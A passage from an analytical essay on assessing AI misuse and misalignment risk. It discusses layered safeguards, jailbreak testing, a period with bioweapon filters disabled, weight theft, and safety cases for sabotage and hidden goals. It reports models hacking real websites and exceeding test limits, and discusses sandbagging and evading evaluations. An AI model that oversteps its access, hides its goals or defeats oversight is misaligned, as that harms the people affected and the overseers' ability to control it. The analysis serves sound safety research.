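which is still four times the limit. The company then adds a second layer, a team that reviews suspicious accounts and bans them, and this team also misses one group in ten. If the two layers fail independently, a group gets past both 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10). The residual risk falls to 0.0004, and the model passes.

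But the layers may share a weakness. Perhaps the review team relies on an AI model that learned from the same examples as the classifier, so a request that fools one also fools the other. Suppose this happens in 5% of attempts, and each layer still misses 10% overall. In the remaining 95% of attempts, each layer then fails about 5.3% of the time, and the overall chance that both fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053.

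The residual risk is 0.04 × 0.053, or about 0.0021, and the model does not pass.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Each layer misses 10% of attempts in both calculations, so a company testing each layer separately would get the same results in either case. The outcomes differ only because one calculation assumes that the layers fail independently.

| Safeguards | Attempts that get through | Added attacks per year | Within the limit? |
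|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.04 | No |
| One layer | 10% | 0.004 | No |
| Two independent layers | 1% | 0.0004 | Yes |
| Two layers with a shared weakness | 5.3% | 0.0021 | No |
| Three layers with the same shared weakness | 5.0% | 0.0020 | No |

A third layer hardly helps if it has the same weakness. The company would do better to make the shared cause of failure rarer, since two layers would be enough if that cause occurred in fewer than about 1.8% of attempts.

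Real safeguards probably share weaknesses. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic combines classifiers with access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact. Most of these depend on an AI model recognising that a text is dangerous. Identity checks are more likely to fail independently, because they don't depend on how a request is worded. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, describes the safeguards the Forum's member companies use or are researching, and calls the state of the field "nascent".

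An average failure rate can also mislead if safeguards work better against some attackers than others. Suppose one skilled group accounts for 0.03 of the 0.04 added attacks and nine novice groups account for the other 0.01. The safeguards stop 99% of the novices' attempts but only half of the skilled group's. Averaged across the ten groups, they stop 94% of attempts, which suggests a residual risk of about 0.0024. The correct figure is 0.0151, more than six times as high, because the skilled group gets through most often and accounts for most of the added attacks.

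If every safeguard stopped working, the company would use up a year's permitted risk in about nine days (0.001 / 0.04 = 2.5% of a year), assuming attackers could exploit the failure immediately.

### What a test can prove

If a safeguard fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/n. A company that sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say that the failure rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

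The worked example needs much less testing. About 120 trials with no successful attack would show that fewer than 2.5% of attempts get through, as long as testers attack all the layers together. Testing them together also removes the need to assume that the layers fail independently, because a weakness they share would show up as a failure of the whole system.

However, each trial would have to be a complete attempt to cause harm, and most published scores measure something smaller. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt breaks a model's chemical or biological safeguards. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, someone who tried twenty times would have a 69% chance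 of breaking Gemini's chemical safeguards at least once, and a 25% chance with Astra. But making a weapon takes many correct answers, and one successful jailbreak may yield only a few of them. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they are not estimates of residual risk.

A larger problem is that attackers adapt when something fails and can reuse or share whatever works, so their attempts are not random trials. A safeguard that fails on one prompt in 30,000 is almost perfect until somebody publishes that prompt, after which other attackers can use it too.

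Anthropic's tests of an early set of classifiers in 2025 show the difference. On 10,000 attack prompts written by an AI model, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. With so many prompts, the sampling error was less than half a percentage point. Human testers had spent more than 3,000 hours on a stricter prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly any harmful request. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the newer version. Within about a week, four people had got answers to all eight of its test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% figure was a precise measure of how often a fixed set of attacks worked, but the public could invent new ones.

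### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Because determined testers usually break safeguards eventually, many evaluators now measure how long this takes or how much it costs. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute broke the safeguards of every frontier system they tried. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took them about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

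Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement in resistance to engineering work on the safeguards, so a developer can't assume that its next model will be safer just because it is more capable.

Five hours is short compared with the weeks or months a biological attack would take, but that is how long specialists needed. A novice might need far longer or never succeed. Once somebody shares a working jailbreak, though, a novice may need only minutes.

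In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It took less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while FAR.AI did not manage it with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two models may still be breakable, but the gap is large enough to matter.

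An attacker who can choose between these models will probably choose a cheap one, as long as it is capable enough. FAR.AI therefore proposes a minimum standard of defences that some developers already use. This rule is sensible because a company can adopt a defence that works elsewhere without first estimating how much risk it removes.

Other organisations run standard attacks on many models. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines a "Resilience Gap" as the drop in a system's safety score when testers add common jailbreaks to ordinary harmful requests. Its first results covered 39 text models. These tests make models easy to compare, but they probably overstate the safety of models trained against familiar attacks.

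Safeguards also block harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well models answer harmless requests as well as how reliably they refuse harmful ones. The tradeoff between the two is severe when misuse is rare. If one request in a million is dangerous, a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests blocks about 5,000 of them for every dangerous one it could catch.

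Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5's cyber classifiers than for earlier models. Later, in August 2026, it retrained the biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests, and checked that it still generally caught dangerous ones. The change may well have been right, but it meant that any failure rate testers had already measured for the classifier was out of date.

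Records of real misuse are another kind of evidence. Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to measure how far AI had increased the speed, scale and depth of each attacker's work. According to the radio station WDBO, some people had tried to use the company's models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Such records confirm that people make these attempts, but a developer can count only the attempts it detects, so the count may fall if its safeguards get worse at detecting misuse.

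### From testers' hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could turn such measurements into an estimate of residual risk. The attacker it considers is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The $30,000 limit is a hundred times what it cost FAR.AI to break the two weaker models.

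The developer first asks specialists to write a set of harmful requests that covers the main routes to the harm. It then pays a red team, people who attack the system to test it, to get these requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered as they spent more time.

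Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the testing and make the results erratic, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. To determine how much time to add, a separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

The next step is to calculate how much this delay reduces the risk. Let a be the number of attempts each year, D the harm from each success, and f(t) the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend. Let p₀(t) be the chance of success after time t without the model, and p₂(t) the chance with the protected model. The added risk is

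U = a · D · [ ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt − ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt ].

To find p₂, the developer starts from p₁, the chance of success with an unprotected model, and adds the time that attackers lose to the safeguards:

p₂( r/Q + E(r) ) = p₁( r/Q ).

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number an attacker makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

Suppose a novice makes 10 requests a day and has a 5% chance of success after 300 requests, or 30 days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches that 5% chance only after 90 days. If 50% of novices would persist for 30 days but only 10% for 90, the safeguards reduce the number who get that far by 80%.

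This calculation shows why universal jailbreaks matter so much. If a novice can find one in seven hours and keep using it, the safeguards add only seven hours to a 30-day project, and hardly anyone will give up. The safeguards reduce the risk only if novices cannot find the jailbreak, or if the developer bans their accounts or fixes the weakness quickly.

Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release, and even buy jailbreaks on the black market, as an attacker might. They also simulate what would happen if a universal jailbreak made every safeguard useless. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because attackers need time to make progress. A developer that promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would stay within the limit, but a month would be far too long for an attack that takes a few days.

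The method rests on assumptions that Clymer and colleagues admit are partly false, though they think a developer can choose cautious versions. For example, it assumes that attempts are independent and their number stays fixed. A published jailbreak could violate this assumption by helping many attackers at once and encouraging new ones to try. The method also works poorly when a few answers are enough to cause harm, or when there are too many routes to harm to test. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that making every input cautious could produce false alarms.

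The main advantage of measuring the remaining risk is that the developer's decision to keep a model available depends on an estimate that can change. If testers find a faster way past the safeguards, the estimate rises. A rule that only requires the developer to have classifiers would give the same result before and after that discovery.

### Grading jailbreaks

Developers that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of jailbreaks, have to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic runs a programme on HackerOne for jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* points out that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to a developer.

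Governments also need to judge how serious a jailbreak is. According to AI Frontiers, the US government shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak that worked only for a narrow set of tasks. At the time, companies and officials had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks when the model returned. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates the draft to 30 June 2026 and names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as co-drafters. On 10 November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale, which grades a jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the Forum's scale to CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software flaws.

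Anthropic's draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step up is supposed to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add the scores:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
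- How easily can an attacker find it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower it. The rule is well chosen because a company under pressure will more often want to lower a rating than raise it.

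The scale measures how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe if it had happened before any other tool could find the flaw. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

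This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but because the baseline moves, a jailbreak can be rated less severe even as attackers become more dangerous. The draft also covers only cyberattacks, and a severity level is not a probability. To estimate residual risk, an assessor would need to know how many jailbreaks of each level people find in a year and how many days each stays open. Developers with bug bounties could publish both figures.

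### Eleven months without filters

All of these measurements assume that the safeguards are switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most important safeguards had been off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

Anthropic began using classifiers to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic's policy covers. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably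 have got a job at one of these vendors.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off blocking as well as the logging that would have alerted reviewers, so nobody could find the problem without going back to the raw conversations. This was a common-cause failure, in which one setting disabled two layers that an assessor might have counted as independent.

Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

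That conclusion is plausible, particularly since most of the conversations were short. But it depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses dangerous content, and one serious attacker among 50,000 people would have changed it. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained undiscovered.

The rule was that models above the known-weapons threshold should run with these safeguards. A rule-based audit would have found the gap almost immediately if the auditor had listed every way of reaching the models and sent a test request through each one. An auditor who only read the company's documents and tested the public product would have found the filters working and given a pass. An auditor who found the gap would have recorded a clear fail whether or not anyone had misused the access, and would have recorded the same fail if the setting had affected five trusted employees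 instead of 50,000 contractors.

A probabilistic model can represent that difference. In the worked example, two independent layers leave a residual risk of 0.0004. If a share s of attackers use a route with no filters, the residual risk becomes

0.04 × s + 0.0004 × (1 − s),

which exceeds 0.001 once s is above about 1.5%. An assessor who did this calculation would have seen that even a little-used route could decide the verdict, and would have had a strong reason to check the contractors' platforms.

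Nobody did, because Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons, a correction that *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes as quiet. A more sophisticated calculation would not have helped, because it would also have left out the platforms.

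The same omission could occur in a safety case. Clymer and colleagues include a claim that the safeguards will stay in place while the model is in use. Their evidence is the developer's commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards. But at Anthropic, the company's own software removed the safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises AI safety cases more broadly because most argue only that a model is safe to release. Engineers in other industries collect evidence from the start of development until they retire a system, and they do not call an aircraft safe merely because it did not crash in tests. Anthropic would have needed to follow up a check at release whenever it opened a new route to its models.

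Assessors could also include the chance of a gap that nobody has found. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that an unfiltered route exists, and that a tenth of attackers would find and use it. The expected residual risk roughly doubles, from 0.0004 to 0.0008. If the chance is 20%, the risk is about 0.0012 and the model fails.

Recent incidents suggest that the chance is not negligible. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about another fault on the same platforms, which had let a few contractors use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers that block requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Mowshowitz points to a separate lapse in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real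 websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that by the end of August the company was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. These controls are worth having, but regularly sending a test request through every route would also catch faults not caused by employees' mistakes.

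### Stolen and openly released weights

Most safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who has the weights can run it without classifiers, identity checks, monitoring or bans. The model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but further training can remove them. Davies reports that, across the systems the UK AI Security Institute tested, models with openly released weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

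An assessor who counts safeguards must therefore also estimate the chance that somebody steals the weights. If thieves published the weights of the model in the worked example, the residual risk would return to about 0.04. Suppose the chance of this is 5% a year. The expected residual risk in the first year is then

0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.0024,

more than twice the limit, even though the filters pass every test.

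The risk from theft accumulates because a company cannot recall stolen weights the way it can repair a filter. With the same 5% chance each year, the probability that the weights have leaked reaches 40% after ten years, and the expected risk rises to about 0.016 attacks a year. The real increase might be smaller, because a government that stole the weights might keep them to itself, and an old model adds less risk once attackers can get better ones elsewhere. But an assessment that sets the chance of theft at zero is wrong, because no company can yet rule out theft by the most capable states.

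If a developer releases a model's weights, people can get them without stealing them. The developer cannot close an account or fix a weakness in copies that other people already have, so it cannot promise to respond within a month, as Clymer and colleagues' safety case requires. An assessor should treat the residual risk as equal to the inherent risk unless there is good evidence that the model's refusals survive determined attempts to remove them. For the same reason, a capability threshold that is safe for a closed model with filters may be much too high for an open one.

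Developers of open models can argue that society will adapt, for example by using the same models to find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them. Clymer and colleagues leave this argument out of their safety case but note that their formula can include it, because such measures reduce either an attacker's chance of success or the harm from each attack. For the model in the worked example, these measures would have to cut the added risk by a factor of forty without filters.

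## Reaching a verdict when parts of the risk cannot be measured

Testers can time how long it takes to break a filter, but they can't similarly test how often a model would secretly work against its developer. Researchers call this danger misalignment, meaning that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. A capability rule doesn't show whether a model is misaligned, because nobody can infer a model's goals from its score on a programming test. A numerical estimate would need the probability that the model has harmful hidden goals, and there are no past cases from which to calculate it. Developers have therefore started to write structured arguments that end in a verdict such as "very low" risk.

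Anthropic's policy required such an argument once a model crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but the company found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 explains that the company decided to write such an argument for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would no longer depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities".

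### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a main claim. The writer breaks it into smaller claims, explains why the main claim follows from them, and gives evidence for each. Suppose a developer wants to claim that using a model inside the company carries little risk of sabotage. It might argue that:

- training gave the model no reason to develop harmful goals;
- tests found no sign of such goals;
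- the model could not have hidden them from the tests;
- safeguards would stop most harmful actions anyway.

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt one of these steps a defeater. The writer has to answer it with more evidence, weaken the claim, or admit that the doubt remains. In this example, an obvious defeater is that the model may recognise when someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave well only then.

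Suppose that before testing, the developer estimates a 5% chance that the model has harmful goals. If the tests would detect such goals 90% of the time and never give a false positive, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 0.5%. If evaluation awareness reduces the detection rate to 20%, a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 4%.

A map of scenarios, such as an event tree, starts from a cause and traces the harms that could follow. Someone writing a safety case already knows the conclusion and looks for support for it, which is why Touzet and colleagues warned against using a safety case in place of a risk model. The two can be used together if the map lists the ways harm could happen and the safety case explains why each is unlikely.

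*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. A safety case can combine evidence with no common unit, such as a study of a model's internal workings and a record of who can access its weights. An event tree has no obvious place for either kind of evidence until someone converts it into a probability.

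### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic published its first full attempt in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 as it stood that summer. It defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

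Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report concludes with moderate confidence that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. The report does not treat these two points as sufficient, so it also examines the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one.

Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" over "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a level set in advance. This is candid, but without a preset limit, no finding could count as a failure. If they had concluded that the risk was "moderate", they would have had no standard for deciding whether that was too high.

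An internal team and METR each reviewed the pilot, and both endorsed the rating but doubted some of the evidence. METR mainly objected that Opus 4 might do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious, though it considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited abilities. METR wrote that it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "low", but Anthropic had written "very low". Less than a year later, news outlets reported on Anthropic's move from one of these ratings to the other.

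### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, shortly after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic again concluded that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". It made four general claims and applied them to eight pathways to sabotage. These include doing safety research badly on purpose, planting hidden flaws in code, copying the model's weights to outside computers, and manipulating decisions in a major government.

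The first claim was that Anthropic's training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursued dangerous goals. Anthropic offered three kinds of evidence. Earlier models had been widely used without warning signs. When its researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, those models were usually erratic or quick to confess. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 inspect the tasks used in reinforcement learning and rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly each one rewarded seeking power or influence over the wider world. No task scored above 18, though the check failed to run on a few.

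Anthropic acknowledged that the argument from earlier models would not apply to every future model. It works only if the previous model was trained similarly, was not much less capable, and showed no serious warning signs.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* graded the report's claims separately. A "significant issue" was a flaw that made a claim less certain but did not overturn the report's conclusion.

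| Anthropic's claim | METR's grade for the analysis | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, consistent goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on its abilities make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |
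| Overall risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |

The first of METR's two major objections concerned the alignment assessment, the tests and investigations meant to reveal harmful goals. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and Anthropic had not analysed it in depth. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more.

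The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. It relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff, which METR did not expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably. Anthropic had also made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks, and it had not used extra training to test how well the model could conceal its reasoning.

Some of METR's smaller criticisms matter for anyone writing such a case. Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. It focused on reinforcement learning as the source of misalignment, although harmful goals might also arise earlier in training. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result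 but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered mistakes.

METR still agreed with the overall rating, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model. METR's endorsement is therefore stronger support for the rating as of March than for the release decision in February.

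### A sound rating with a weak argument

Anthropic's first company-wide *Risk Report* (February 2026) relied on the staff survey described earlier to rate the risk from automated research as very low. In May, METR explained why it found the survey inadequate support for that rating.

METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, coarse answer options and a framing that could have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The broadest criticism was that the argument overlooked the possibility that models could speed up AI research dangerously before they could do all of it.

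METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on this evidence alone. It agreed because the rating was also supported by its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR's updated review considered the changes Anthropic planned to make but still found the support inadequate.

Anthropic's rating was probably correct, but its argument had not established that. If a developer reuses a weak argument for its next model, there may be no later evidence to support the conclusion.

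### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Claude Mythos Preview, rated the risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and disclosed errors in the company's processes. In August the rating rose from "very low" to "low".

The August report covered models that existed on 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly.

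Anthropic divided the total risk from misalignment into three parts that add up: harm through the eight pathways, harm through pathways nobody had listed, and harm from misalignment that someone had engineered deliberately. It then split the first part into three kinds. Known misalignment is behaviour that Anthropic has already seen. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model in most situations, while unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in some. For each kind,

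risk = P(misalignment exists) × expected harm if nothing stops it × P(safeguards fail to stop it).

The argument has eight claims, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August words roughly as follows.

| Claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
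| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. The threat modelling covers enough | Sufficient |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low |

The covert capabilities in the first claim are abilities that would let a model deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The formula does not include this claim, but most of the other claims depend on it. Anthropic has found no hidden misalignment and infers that it is unlikely, but that inference is valid only if a model could not have concealed it.

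For the second claim, Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour seen so far comes from models trying too hard to complete a task. It makes an exception for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which is hard to detect.

Four lines of evidence support the third claim:

- Earlier models had shown no severe misalignment.
- Deliberately misaligned models had been easy to spot.
- The training process seemed somewhat unlikely to produce the problem.
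- The alignment assessment had not found it.

Anthropic considers the fourth claim weaker because rare behaviour is harder to catch, but adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe.

For most harm inside the company, the claim that safeguards are likely to work depends on four steps. A model trying to cause harm would probably try more than once. Many of its attempts would probably happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitoring would probably catch at least one, and staff would then probably prevent the harm. The chance that all four steps hold is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps held. If "probably" means 95%, that chance is 81% (0.95⁴). If it means 80%, the chance is only 41%, and the safeguards would more likely fail than work.

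The risks from the eight pathways add up, so if "very low" meant one in a thousand for each, the total could reach one in 125. METR had agreed in March that low risk on every pathway implied low risk overall, but this is true only if each risk is low enough that the total is also low.

The last two claims have the least support. Anthropic argues that its threat modelling is sufficient mostly because it looked carefully for other pathways. It considers engineered misalignment unlikely because it would be hard to plant undetected and few people would have a motive.

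### Why the rating rose

The three website hacks described earlier were among the cybersecurity incidents that made Anthropic less certain about its models. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth case in which a model got into a real outside system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. This makes the incidents weaker evidence of harmful goals, but they still raise doubts about how well Anthropic knew what its models were doing.

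The fourth incident casts the most doubt on the earlier verdicts. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not find it until August, so neither Anthropic nor METR could consider it when they rated that model's risk as very low. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. How reassuring this is depends on how reliably Claude can judge the behaviour of Claude models.

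Another incident occurred during an external test, in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published its August report, so it made its second claim, about known misalignment, without some of the most relevant evidence.

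After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Anthropic also became less confident that severe misalignment would be easy to spot. Anthropic was right to raise the rating before anyone had shown that its models were more dangerous. If a verdict depends on what the developer would have noticed, then learning that the developer notices less than it had thought is a reason to think the risk is higher.

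### Putting numbers on confidence

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg gave a formula for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on arguments that a catastrophe is very unlikely. If A means that the argument is sound,

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A).

The second half of the formula often dominates. To apply the same reasoning to Anthropic's first claim, suppose the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 0.1% if models lack strong covert capabilities and 10% if they have them. An assessor who is 90% sure that they lack them gets

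0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.10 ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1%, and more than nine-tenths of this comes from the case in which the claim is wrong. If the assessor's confidence falls to 80%, the result nearly doubles to 2.1%. More tests that assume the claim is true would barely change either figure.

A conclusion that depends on many claims may also be doubtful, even if each claim is convincing. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

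That figure changes if the claims are not independent. If the same hidden fact would make all ten false and nothing else could make any of them false, the chance that all ten are true is 95%. If no two could be false at once, it is 50%. Knowing only the confidence in each claim narrows the chance to between 50% and 95%.

Dependence has the opposite effect when several lines of evidence support the same conclusion and any one of them would be enough. As with layers of safeguards, one shared weakness can defeat them all. Anthropic's four lines of evidence against pervasive misalignment have this problem, since a model good at hiding it would undermine at least the two that depend on observations of its behaviour or that of earlier models.

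If there is a 60% chance that every step of a safety argument is true, the chance of catastrophe can still be far below 40%, because the system may be safe for reasons the argument left out. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance when the argument failed, and almost none otherwise, the overall chance would be about 0.4%. An assessor has to estimate both how likely the argument is to fail and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did.

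Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in a safety case. Graydon and Holloway reviewed these techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They showed that the techniques could produce implausible results, and found little evidence that they would be trustworthy in practice. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an AI safety case about cyber misuse. They found this difficult, but the attempt helped improve the case.

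Such calculations are more useful for finding the claim that matters most than for producing a final figure. In the example above, an hour spent investigating whether models can hide their abilities is far more useful than one spent on another test that assumes they can't.

### Objections to verdicts in words

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She recommended that they look for ways it could be unsafe instead. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed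 from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Developers can reply that they ask other people to attack the argument. Anthropic used both an internal stress-testing team and METR, and in August it listed ways its argument could fail, including stronger covert capabilities and more evaluation awareness than it believed. It also published a review by Claude.

Reviewing the developer's argument helps expose weak claims, as METR's reviews show, but is less likely to reveal omissions. A reviewer who starts from that argument may never consider a danger the developer left out, such as the contractors' platforms that ran without biological filters. It would be better for one group to search for routes to harm before it sees the case for safety.

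Verbal ratings can also hide differences of several orders of magnitude. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and the right decision would differ between the two if millions of lives were at stake. The April update shows the problem on a smaller scale, because Anthropic thought the risk had risen but used the same label. When the rating moved to "low" in August, readers could not tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

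Publishing a range for the probability of hidden misalignment would make the uncertainty plain, even if developers object that any figure would be partly invented. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also has to judge things it cannot measure directly, defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 0–10%. A developer could define its own ratings in bands, as Wisakanto and colleagues do, and say when the evidence spans several of them.

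The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, has more generally accused developers of unreasonable confidence in the safety frameworks of early 2025. Anthropic has partly answered this accusation in the later reports by publishing its doubts, inviting criticism and raising a rating because it knew less than it had thought. But the accusation still has force, because even METR, which accepted the rating for Opus 4.6, was uncertain whether the model could hide harmful goals, and a wrong answer could undermine much of the rest of the assessment.

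### OpenAI's guidelines for training

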